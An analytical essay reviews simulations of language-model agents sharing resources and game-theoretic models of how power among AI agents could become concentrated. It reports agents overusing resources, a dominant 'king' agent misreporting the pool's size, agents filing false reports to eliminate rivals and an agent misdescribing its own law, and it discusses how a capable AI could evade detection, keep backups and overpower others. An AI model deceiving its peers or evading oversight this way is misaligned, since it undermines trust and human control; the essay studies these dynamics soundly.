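An experimenter wrote the principles that Chassang's farms started with. In other simulations, language-model agents share a resource and have to settle on a limit themselves. These are the closest tests so far of whether ten agents could agree on a cap and keep to it, and many use a simulated fishery.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others took and can talk about it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below five tons it never recovers. A group succeeds if its fish last twelve months.

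The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a total of 50. If each took 12 instead, the lake would hold 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, less than the 60 they planned to catch.

Most groups tested at that time exhausted their shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in the fishery game and five in each of two equivalent games, about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 8 of its 15 runs. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did so. The researchers attributed the failures to poor foresight, and agents did significantly better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

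Foresight doesn't stop an agent whose goal is to take more than its share. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The success rate fell to 33.3 per cent. In one run the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they had no way to punish it except by overfishing too.

Newer models do better on average, but they vary widely. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them on a lake of the same size, where each agent also needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. The fish and at least one agent lasted twelve rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5 per cent. All five GPT-5.4 Mini groups finished intact. All five Claude Haiku 4.5 groups emptied the lake, on average in under three rounds. The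 Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished, but they caught so little that most of their members starved.

Restraint may be harder for larger groups. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in a variant with less predictable regrowth. Leaderless groups of eight GPT-4o agents or twenty GPT-4.1 agents never lasted six rounds, but groups with elected leaders often did.

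### Laws written as programs

In Rehm's tests described so far, the agents could talk but not pass laws. In the full version, GovSim-SelfGovern, they can pass binding ones. After each harvest, the five agents hold a discussion, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. The simulation runs the program on a copy of the fishery and reports any errors, and the agent that proposed the law gets two chances to fix them. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round unless the agents repeal it.

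Laws can cap catches, confiscate any excess, move savings between agents and a common treasury, remove a member, or cap the number of agents, but they can't create resources out of nothing.

Rehm compared groups with and without laws at three levels of scarcity, running each combination 40 times. A group counted as surviving if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. Members removed by law didn't count as starved.

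| Lake | Sustainable catch per round, once the lake reaches its final size | Needed to feed five agents | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were abundant. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only the run with laws survived, and in 3 only the run without them did. This difference is significant as a single comparison (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The effect varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four in five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

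On the two scarcer lakes, laws made no significant difference. The smallest lake can feed exactly four agents at 7 each, for a total of 28. Without savings, no catch cap can keep all five agents alive there for long, so the group has to lose a member for the rest to survive.

### Why the remedy lost the vote

The agents often proposed removing members, but rarely agreed to it. The next table covers 2,171 proposals from all three lakes.

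| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Sharing resources | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with no victim yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

On the smallest lake, agents proposed 118 removal laws whose previews named at least one agent to be removed. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, often including the agent that proposed the law. Agents that would have been removed voted for these 91 laws only 6 per cent of the time, and those that would have stayed voted for them 18 per cent of the time.

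Only one of the 91 proposals passed. Its author, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, called it an emergency population cap. It removed four of the five agents, including the author, and passed by three votes to two, with all three votes in favour coming from agents it removed. The author described it as a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Among the groups that used ordinary majority voting on the smallest lake, only this one lasted twelve rounds without starvation.

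Rehm then tested what made removal so unpopular. He took a conservation law that a group had passed, which would remove an agent if the stock fell below a set level. He varied that level so that the removal would happen either immediately, in which case the preview showed which agent would go, or only in a later round. Across eight models and almost 2,400 ballots covering these and other variants, agents approved immediate removal 8 per cent of the time and deferred removal 55 per cent.

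Two-thirds of the agents mentioned the deferred removal when explaining their votes, so they hadn't overlooked it, and the gap remained when they saw the law's full code instead of a summary. Anonymity doesn't explain most of the gap. In a follow-up, an immediate removal passed 15 per cent of the time when its preview gave only the number of victims, compared with 9 per cent when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the removal was deferred.

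Approval of a deferred law fell by 38.6 percentage points when an added line identified the voter as its future victim, but by only 5.5 points when the line identified somebody else. Similarly, rivals negotiating a pact agree more readily behind a veil of uncertainty, when they don't know whom it will hurt.

The ten agents might therefore find it easy to pass a law that any agent exceeding 100 processors will lose them all. Enforcing it could be harder, because the simulation executes the law in GovSim-SelfGovern, while agents without an external enforcer would have to act against a particular offender themselves. That situation is closer to the ballots in which only 8 per cent of votes favoured removal. Agents might be more willing to punish a real offender, since the agents facing removal in those ballots had broken no rule. But the high approval of deferred penalties shows only that agents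 will vote for them.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When a group faced starvation, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. The rate was 91 per cent after they read a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after they read a note telling them to look after themselves. A note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning reduced approval of removing another agent by 28 points, because the proposed law met neither condition. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval by only 10 points. A limit that agents kept might therefore fail after a minor change to their instructions.

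### More reasoning, one ruler or more savings

Rehm tried three changes to the rules on the smallest lake, again with 40 runs each. The first let the models reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions, and survival rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Agents passed 62 per cent of proposals, up from 24 per cent, and enacted 47 of 156 proposed removal laws, up from 5 of 147. All eleven groups that survived did so by reducing their membership.

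A second change let one agent enact laws without a vote. This dictator enacted every removal law that came up, but survival reached only 15 per cent, not significantly better than under majority rule. This may be partly because groups under a dictator passed too few laws, about 3.3 per run compared with 10.6 in the groups that reasoned at length. Other games with a boss or king test concentrated power more directly.

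The third change gave the group a treasury of 100 units. Survival again rose to 27.5 per cent, but this time ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Five agents need 35 units a round and the shrunken lake can supply 28, so a well-managed group falls 7 short each round. The treasury could cover that gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the whole game. Even so, most groups overfished or failed to share out the treasury in time.

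Savings would help agents keep a growth limit in a similar way. If the ten agents shared a reserve of spare processors, they could support a member that was struggling under its cap instead of letting it fail or break the limit. The strongest agent might be tempted to seize the reserve, but no agent in Rehm's game could take the treasury by force.

The timing of removals may matter too. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived, but only one of the six whose first removal came in the seventh round or later did. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument that a group has the best chance of enforcing a growth limit while the breach is small.

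### Overuse without conversation

Unlike Rehm's agents, which could negotiate, the agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken from a shared power reserve. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity supply, with surplus power by day and a shortage at night. They could store power, cut their own use, or add to and draw from the reserve. Each had instructions to keep its own service running.

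The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once agents drained it too far. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved it when their combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was a fifth above that rate, they asked for an average of 21 per cent more than the rate over the first twelve rounds. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, so the same agents had less power later.

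The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users who gave the next round a weight of 0.95 (the δ of the earlier games) would have preserved the reserve even under scarcity. Selfish incentives therefore did not make the collapse inevitable. The models behaved more like users who gave the future less weight. But because the agents couldn't see one another's withdrawals, they couldn't threaten to respond to them, so the game tests individual foresight more than mutual enforcement.

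Agents that can't talk may still coordinate if they reason from their shared situation instead of trying to predict each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, point out that copies of one model can get stuck when predicting each other, because they all make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way. The researchers instead had each agent work out a division of labour from the shared situation, then take the part that matched its publicly assigned role. The role served as a focal point that let identical agents tell their parts apart. In GovSim without messages, this method raised the total catch from 207 to 400.

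### Hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies as programs and then ran the programs, because running hundreds of models for many rounds is slow. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for strategies that put the group first, and half asked for selfish ones. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

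Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. On the welfare scale, 0 per cent is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
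|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Paying to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In small groups, group-minded strategies sometimes play only with one another and do very well, so others copy them. If half the population is group-minded, the chance that a group contains only group-minded strategies is about one in sixteen for a group of four, and less than one in ten quintillion for a group of 64. Selfish strategies in a large group therefore nearly always have someone to exploit.

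This result supports the theoretical expectation that restraint becomes harder in larger populations, but the study left out most of the proposed remedies. The players were anonymous, so nobody could identify or exclude a selfish one, and they couldn't negotiate. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations need institutions to provide such remedies, but they did not test whether these would work.

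### Norms that agents judge for themselves

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents have more responsibility for enforcement. The agents choose how much effort to put into fishing and have to discover the consequences, because nobody gives them the formula. Every round they propose norms in ordinary language and vote for one. They also decide whether to punish anyone, which harms the punisher as well as the offender. Agents can see how well some of the others are doing and imitate them.

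Gupta and colleagues compared groups of fishing agents that could vote on a norm, imitate one another, do both or do neither. Each run lasted 50 rounds unless the fish ran out or an agent starved first. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds without voting or imitation, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. With voting alone, groups that started with selfish norms lasted 38.2 rounds. Imitation may have hurt groups that started with selfish norms by spreading the habits of agents that profited from overfishing.

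The benefit of voting fits the idea that a shared standard helps a group coordinate, but it depended on the model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. The researchers varied voting and imitation but not punishment, so it isn't clear whether the agents kept to a norm because they feared punishment or because they had just agreed on it.

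Agents can also misuse the power to punish. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in three simulated settings, including a fishery. The researchers had trained or instructed half the agents to behave badly. In the simplest system, any report removed its target. Under this system, badly behaved agents often filed false reports to remove rivals in the two settings where agents competed for users. Agents that had become badly behaved through training on unrelated harmful material filed false reports without being told to.

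In the fishery, those same trained agents mostly reported real offenders, because another agent's overfishing left less for them. This gives some hope for a growth limit, since the nine agents would also lose processors to an offender. But agents explicitly told to win at all costs filed false reports even in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt reduced the problem by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and increasing the penalty for repeated false ones. This holds accusers accountable for their own conduct, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards, although the simulation checks them instead of other agents.

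The content of the rules also matters. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for good constitutions in a small grid world. Six agents in two teams had 40 turns to gather materials for building projects, and an Overseer removed the lowest contributor every ten turns. The researchers scored each constitution on productivity, survival and lack of conflict, with a maximum score of 0.6.

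A human-written constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one written by Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.332. An automated search that repeatedly revised the rules and tested them in the game reached 0.556. The top rule it produced was to immediately deposit any material the team needed. Agents following the human-written rules spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and other social activity. Agents following the rules from the search spent less than 1 per cent, since they could predict what their teammates would do.

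This is further evidence that agents coordinate more easily on precise rules than on vague ones. But the search optimised the rules for this game, and the agents neither wrote them nor voted on them. The evolved constitution also made the agents more productive instead of restraining them. A search that rewarded output might find rules that encouraged growth.

### From catching fish to limiting growth

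In the fisheries, a greedy agent gets more fish but no more power, because it can't use the fish to buy a second boat, copy itself or resist punishment. The games therefore omit the main reason growth is harder to limit than other conduct. Rehm's laws can cap the number of agents, but no agent can create another, so the cap can only keep the group at five or shrink it.

The simulations also do much of the enforcing. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation is an external enforcer that carries out whatever the majority decides. An agent can't ignore a law that removes it or hide its catch from the program that applies a cap, so passing a law is almost the same as keeping it, at least until the agents repeal it. Gupta and colleagues come closer to self-enforcement because their agents judge breaches and decide whether to punish, but the offender still can't refuse the penalty.

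Most runs are short. If a group has a 75 per cent chance of surviving twelve rounds and the risk stays constant, its chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 9 per cent. The risk might fall as the group accumulates good laws, or rise as agents find ways round them. Twelve rounds are too few to tell, and far too few to show the slow erosion by copying and selection that Chassang and others predict. The imitation study by Willis and colleagues covers many more generations, but its agents have no laws.

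Many of these experiments also use the same model for every agent. This is realistic for a population that grew by copying one agent, and it may make agreement easier because the agents interpret a rule in much the same way, but they also miss the same problems. Results for different models range from complete success to complete failure on the same abundant lake, so they give little idea of how a mixed group would behave. One careless member could empty the lake, or more careful members might restrain it. In the Hugging Face break-in, some agents followed rule-breaking peers and others refused.

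A more direct test of a growth limit would let agents spend their catch on more boats or copies of themselves, so that breaking the limit made an agent stronger. It would leave detection and punishment to the agents, mix several models, and run long enough for the original agents' offspring to replace them. Researchers could compare groups in which agents can still stop an overgrown member with groups in which one agent starts out too strong for the others to stop.

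## Which distributions of power break mutual restraint?

A group can stop an overgrown member only if the agents willing to resist it have more combined power than the member and its allies. This condition can fail even before any agent has grown. If ten agents have power 1 each, an offender could face nine opponents. But if three of those nine side with the offender and two stay neutral, the remaining four only match the power of the offender's group.

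Suppose one agent has power 4 and the other nine have 1 each. If seven of the nine would resist the strongest agent and two would stay out, the resisters outweigh it by 7 to 4. This unequal group can enforce its limit, while a group of equals may be unable to, so equal power is neither necessary nor sufficient for mutual restraint.

Equal shares of a resource also don't guarantee equal power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an authoritarian ruler who buys off rivals with some of the spoils has not shared power unless he would lose by taking them back. Where institutions are weak, such a deal can still be self-enforcing if the rivals have coercive means of their own. Similarly, ten agents with 100 processors each have unequal power if one of them can switch off the others' electricity.

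### Coalitions that turn on their own members

Agents deciding whether to resist must also consider what happens after they win, because a coalition that can remove an offender may then remove one of its own members. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

In this model, each agent has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove the rest, who lose all influence. The survivors can then do the same to one another. Nobody can make a binding promise. Each agent most wants to be in the final group, and prefers less powerful partners there because members divide the benefits in proportion to their power.

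With powers of 3, 4 and 5, all three agents stay together. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest agent outweighs the other two combined, so it removes them.

When four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the three weakest hold 12 of the 18 units and can remove the strongest. They can do so safely because they then form the stable trio from the first example. The strongest agent could propose a different trio that included itself, but its partners would get smaller shares. For instance, the agent with 3 units gets 3/12 of the benefits in a trio with the agents that have 4 and 5, but only 3/13 with those that have 4 and 6.

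The fourth agent would be safer if it were weaker. If its power were 2, it would join the agents with 3 and 4 to remove the one with 5. If its power were between 6 and 12, the other three could still remove it, but above 12 it would rule alone. An agent that can grow only slowly therefore has a selfish reason to stay small, while one that can jump from 6 to 13 before the others react has a reason to grow.

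Exact equality can make a group less stable. If three agents have power 1 each, any two can remove the third, and neither can then remove the other because each has only half of the remaining power. Slight differences in power would protect all three.

Larger groups of near-equals can have a related problem. In a group of four, five or six, some trio holds more than half of the power and can safely remove the rest. A group of seven is stable because removing anyone would take at least four members, and the four, five or six who remained would then break up further. The next stable size is 15. If our ten agents differed only slightly in power, the seven weakest would therefore remove the three strongest.

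Making removal harder doesn't always help either. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of the group's power instead of just over half. In the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger agents hold 75 per cent and can remove the weakest. Neither can then remove the other, since the stronger has only 56 per cent of their combined power. The stricter rule makes it safe for these two to remove the third agent because it protects them from each other afterwards.

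These results depend on three strong assumptions: removing a member uses up nothing, the stronger side always wins, and nobody's power grows. Agents that traded with one another would lose something with each removal, so they might tolerate more members than the model predicts. But in the model, agents may refuse to join a winning coalition because they expect to be its next victims, a danger that a simple count of resisters leaves out.

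### How decisive is superior force?

The stronger side doesn't always win real conflicts. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied how this affects groups whose members can seize and defend resources with no higher authority regulating them. He called this situation anarchy but argued that it could be orderly. His examples include rival nations, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, and animals that defend territories.

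Economists often describe such conflicts with a contest formula. If two agents put forces F₁ and F₂ into a fight, the first wins with probability

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much superior force improves the odds of winning. In Hirshleifer's analysis, anarchy lasts only if m is low enough and every participant earns enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy, or to a scramble in which nobody holds on to resources.

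To see why decisiveness matters, suppose one agent starts with twice the resources of another, and both devote the same fraction to fighting. After each round, they hold resources in proportion to their chances of winning.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger agent's chance of winning at first | Its lead after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.09 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 74% | About 10 to 1 |
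| 2 | 80% | 256 to 1 |

When m is below 1, the lead shrinks and the agents return to near-equality. When m is above 1, the lead grows until one agent has almost everything, so a small accidental advantage can end an equal distribution even if no agent set out to dominate.

The agents must also have enough resources left after fighting to survive. In the simplest version of the model, each of N equal agents devotes a fraction m(N − 1)/(N − m) of its resources to fighting. With ten agents and m at 0.5, each would use about 47 of its 100 processors to fight and 53 to work. With m at 0.8, it would have only 22 left for work. If each agent needed 40 working processors to survive, the group would survive with m at 0.5 but not at 0.8.

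Adding agents makes survival harder. Twenty agents sharing the same 1,000 processors would have 50 each, and with m at 0.5 each could use only about 26 for work. A limit on the number of agents could therefore help preserve peace as well as resources.

Low decisiveness protects weak agents from strong ones, but it also weakens punishment by giving an isolated offender a better chance of surviving the group's attack. Nine agents of power 1 attacking a lone offender of power 1 would win 90 per cent of the time if m were 1, but only 75 per cent if m were 0.5.

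The effect of unequal power also depends on the formula used to model a contest. In an earlier article, Hirshleifer contrasted contests that depend on the ratio of the two sides' forces with contests that depend on the difference. If only the ratio matters, an agent with power 1.2 has the same advantage over one with power 1 as it would have if both grew tenfold. If the difference matters, that growth might raise its chance of winning from 55 per cent to 88 per cent. In that case, a rule that fixes each agent's share of power but lets the total increase would make the group less stable over time.

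Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict* (2006), knew of no attempt to estimate either kind of formula from data, and it is even less clear which would suit agents that attack one another's software. They also describe models in which patience leads to war, because winning now improves the victor's position for many years. In the earlier two-agent game, by contrast, patience made restraint easier.

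In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, Papazyan (2024) uses a difference formula to study whether equality lasts when agents can keep investing in power. Their power wears away unless they replace it, and building it faster is increasingly difficult. Competition can keep power evenly shared in small societies, but in sufficiently large ones, power always ends up with one member or a few.

An agent gains most from extra power when its chance of winning is close to one half. Under the usual difference formula, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that chance. This product is 0.25 for two equal agents and falls if either pulls ahead. For ten equal agents it is only 0.09. If one of the ten raises its chance to 0.3, the product rises to 0.21 for that agent and falls to about 0.07 for each of the others, so the leader invests more and the others give up.

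The competitors in Papazyan's paper invest separately and have no agreement to limit their power. The result is therefore an argument for a growth limit in a large group, but it doesn't show that the group could enforce one.

### Attack, defence and detection

Two sides with equal force may still have unequal odds because one is defending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest formula that allows for this. If A is the attacker's force, D the defender's and φ the attacker's chance when they are equal, the attacker wins with probability

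φA^m / [φA^m + (1 − φ)D^m].

Suppose that m is 1 and φ is 0.2, so an attack between equals succeeds one time in five. This protects agents that keep to the limit, but it also protects an offender defending its own machines. Nine agents of size 1 attacking an offender of the same size would win 69 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if neither side had an advantage. Their chance of winning would fall to 50 per cent once the offender reached size 2.25, rather than size 9. Where defence is strong, the group needs ways to punish an offender without invading it, such as cutting off its electricity or refusing to trade.

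The fear of getting caught can deter an attack even when it would probably succeed. Let G be the attacker's gain if nobody detects it, L its loss if the others detect and punish it, and p the chance that they do. An attack pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL.

If G and L are equal, a detection chance above one half deters it. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied such attackers and called them covert adversaries because they cheat only when they are unlikely to get caught.

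An attacker can keep trying only if the others don't punish its failures. If they don't, the defender has to stop every attempt, and an attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. The attacker may also have to stay hidden through many steps. If each of twenty steps carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the chance of being detected at some point is about 88 per cent. Large attacks usually need more steps and more participants, so they may be easier to detect than small ones.

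This argument is weaker against an agent far more capable than the rest. Such an agent might build machines where the others couldn't monitor them, keep backups that would survive any retaliation, and use methods nobody anticipated. If the chance of detection fell to 5 per cent, the punishment would have to be more than 19 times as large as the gain. If the agent could escape punishment, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Both the argument and this reply are theoretical, but they suggest that detection and punishment work best among agents with similar abilities.

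The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of how large a lead would be too large. Two AI systems develop one after the other, and each can attack or defend once it is capable enough. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second system is 15 days behind the leader. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the second system is ready on day 18 and survives. If it is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6 days, the leader defeats it long before it can respond. Even with no lag, whichever system attacks first wins if attacking takes less time than defending, so equal abilities aren't enough to keep the two safe from each other.

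Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect an attack to take less time than either a defence or the lag. They rely partly on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and that defenders may gain it when both invest a great deal. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 1 per cent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. At 50 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to find one. The defender does well only when both sides find nearly everything. At 99.9 per cent, the attacker's chance is about 10 per cent.

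The basic model doesn't include coalitions. Nine agents could tell each other about the flaws they found and repair them together, which would shorten their defence time. If they all had the same flaws, they would have less time to do this, because one successful attack might work against all nine.

### Bosses and kings

These predictions come from mathematics, but one experiment has tested language-model agents with unequal power over a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a simulation called SovSim, in which four agents draw on a pool worth $120. Whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to $120, so together they can take $60 a round indefinitely. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. A group survives if its pool lasts twelve rounds.

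In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and each can take up to $30. In the second version, one agent is a boss with the same $30 cap, but it sees what the others have taken before it chooses. In the third, that agent is a king who can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

Borah ran each model five times in each version, using the same model for all four agents. The table shows how many of the five groups survived.

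| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average fall in survival compared with equals | – | 53% | 77% | 87% |

Adding five other models to the average gives falls of 35, 73 and 87 per cent. Two of the five survived more often than most. All groups of Gemini-3.1-Flash agents survived under a king, and groups of DeepSeek-V3.2 agents survived three times in five under a king who could misreport.

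The word "king" doesn't seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini groups still always collapsed under the dominant agent and GPT-4o groups still always survived. Across the six models in the table, kings used their power to misstate the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less.

Emptying the pool was also a poor choice for a selfish king. Each agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and then nothing, while one who takes $15 earns $20 and starts the next round with a full pool. Many of these kings gave up eleven more rounds of income for an extra $5. In the surviving runs that Borah presents in detail for GPT-4o and o3, the kings took little at first and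 then a large share in the final round, when they had no future income to protect.

SovSim is better evidence on whether dominant agents restrain themselves than on whether others can restrain them. The weaker agents can't talk, form a coalition or punish anyone, and the king's power doesn't grow with what it takes. Inequality also doesn't have to destroy a resource. GPT-5's bosses took more than an equal share in every round, and all five of their pools survived.

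Five runs per version is a small sample. A group with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each run would survive all five about a third of the time. Borah also used the models' least random setting, so the runs may resemble one another more than five independent groups would. Several of the models are much older than the ones companies now use as agents. The steep average decline is good evidence that many models handled dominance badly in this game, but it doesn't show how current models would behave.

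### Power that a count of agents misses

Every model so far assumes that somebody can list the agents and measure their power. But agents may be less independent than they appear. Suppose ten agents each hold 10 per cent of the power, six of them run the same AI model, and one company can change all six with a single update. An inspector who counted agents would find ten equal shares and miss that the company controls 60 per cent of the power, while four other controllers hold 10 per cent each.

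Economists typically measure concentration by squaring each party's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Ten equal agents give a result of 10. If one controller runs six of them and the other four each have their own, counting by controller gives 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. The group then behaves more like two or three independent parties than ten, and the largest controller outweighs all the others combined.

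A shared model can also make resistance fail all at once. Suppose a limit holds only if at least six of nine agents resist an offender, and each has a 90 per cent chance of resisting. Resistance fails less than 1 per cent of the time if the agents decide independently, but 10 per cent of the time if they are identical copies that always make the same decision. A hidden instruction or a shared mistake could stop all the copies from resisting, even if none of them intended to break the limit. However, agents don't always act alike, and at least one refused to join the Hugging Face break-in.

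Suspicion of secret alliances weakens a group even when no such alliances exist. Suppose again that resistance succeeds only if at least six of nine agents join. An agent gains 5 by joining a successful resistance and loses 3 by joining one that fails. It therefore needs to know how likely it is that at least five of the other eight will join.

| Chance that each of the others is loyal | Chance that at least five of eight join | Average result of resisting |
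|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | +4.5 |
| 60% | 59% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 36% | −0.1 |

At 50 per cent, a careful agent does not join the group. If the others know this, they become less likely to join too. An offender might therefore defeat the group by spreading rumours that it has already bought several members.

Control of chips or energy can make a small agent powerful. If one of ten otherwise equal agents owns the power station that supplies five of the others, it can disable them and face only four. The group would be safer if different agents controlled electricity, chips and repairs, and each needed the other two. A supplier that cut off the others would soon lose something it couldn't replace. But the three suppliers could form a cartel against the other seven, which would have nothing comparable to withhold.

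As with Chassang's farms, refusing to trade fails against an agent that no longer needs partners, even if that agent has not grown. Inspectors would therefore have to track which agents depend on which others, as well as how many processors each one has.

The table below lists the distributions considered here. None of the evidence comes from a population of AI agents that governed itself without an external enforcer.

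| Distribution of power | Predicted outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents willing to resist outweigh any offender and its allies | A limit can hold, even if the agents are unequal | Theory |
| Three unequal agents, none stronger than the other two combined | All three stay together | Theory (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin) |
| Ten near-equals that can remove members without loss | The seven weakest remove the three strongest | Theory, calculated from the same model |
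| One agent stronger than all the others combined | It rules, and any limit on it depends on its own restraint | Theory (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin) |
| Equals with enough income, where superior force is not very decisive | They remain roughly equal but spend heavily on fighting | Theory (Hirshleifer) |
| Equals, where superior force is very decisive | A small lead grows until one agent dominates | Theory (Hirshleifer) |
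| Many agents competing for power with no agreed limit | Power ends up with one or a few | Theory (Papazyan) |
| One agent so far ahead that it can attack before others can defend | It defeats the others | Theory (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) |
| One agent that moves last and can take everything | The shared resource usually collapses, though some models hold back | Simulation (Borah) |
| Apparent equals with a shared model, a secret alliance or a single supplier | Resistance may fail suddenly | Theory, from illustrative calculations |
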